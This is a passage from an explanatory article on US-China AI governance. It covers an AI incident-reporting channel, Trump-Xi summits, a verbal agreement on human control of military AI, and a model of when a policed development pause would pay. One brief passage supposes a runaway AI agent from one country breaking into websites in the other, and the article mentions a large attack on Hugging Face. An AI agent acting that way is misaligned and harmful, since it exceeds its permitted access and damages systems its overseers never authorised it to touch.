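Trump and Xi then met in Washington. In a summary quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both. But neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said that he and Xi had not talked much about AI, and had mostly discussed his decision to call it "super intelligence".

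Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the two countries would likely use the channel if an AI agent from one broke into websites in the other. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't slow AI development on either side.

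Both governments reacted coolly to the idea of slowing down. Trump had told American companies not to slow down, and before the summit he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards he ruled out sharing American advances with China because the United States was so far ahead. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's pacing proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", in a passage quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because the essay containing the proposal also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. Four days before the essay appeared, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

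The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would cover good practice in testing advanced models as well as the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out, so neither country has a text to hold the other to. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in the same city, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

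A framework open to every country would be slow to negotiate, and the United States and China would at least have to tolerate it. It could be more useful after those two had agreed on limits, when other countries would have to decide whether to join, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

### Two rivals and one danger

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would have to give up that hope if limits preserved the US lead, and the Straits Times reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. But the United States would lose its lead under limits that let China draw level. Trump's dismissal of the danger is another obstacle.

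On the other side, Gan cites earlier research on international politics, which found that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. If one of two countries breaks a pact, both know who did it, and the other can't leave the punishment to someone else. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy whole classes of missiles while each still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, and Trump's reported agreement on military decisions suggests a similar view. An attack as large as the one on Hugging Face, but on hospitals or power stations in both countries, could change how Trump sees the danger faster than any negotiation.

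A pact with only two main parties would be easier to police, but the two may not want one at the same time. The United States has least reason to accept limits while it is far ahead. If China drew closer, the United States would gain more from a pact, but each side would have less time to respond to a breach. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would be worth policing at the assumed cost. If inspection cost half as much, the shortest catch-up time at which a pause is worth policing would fall to 3.45 months, so a pause could begin. The two governments could therefore make a later pact more likely by developing cheaper inspection now, before either is ready to accept a limit.
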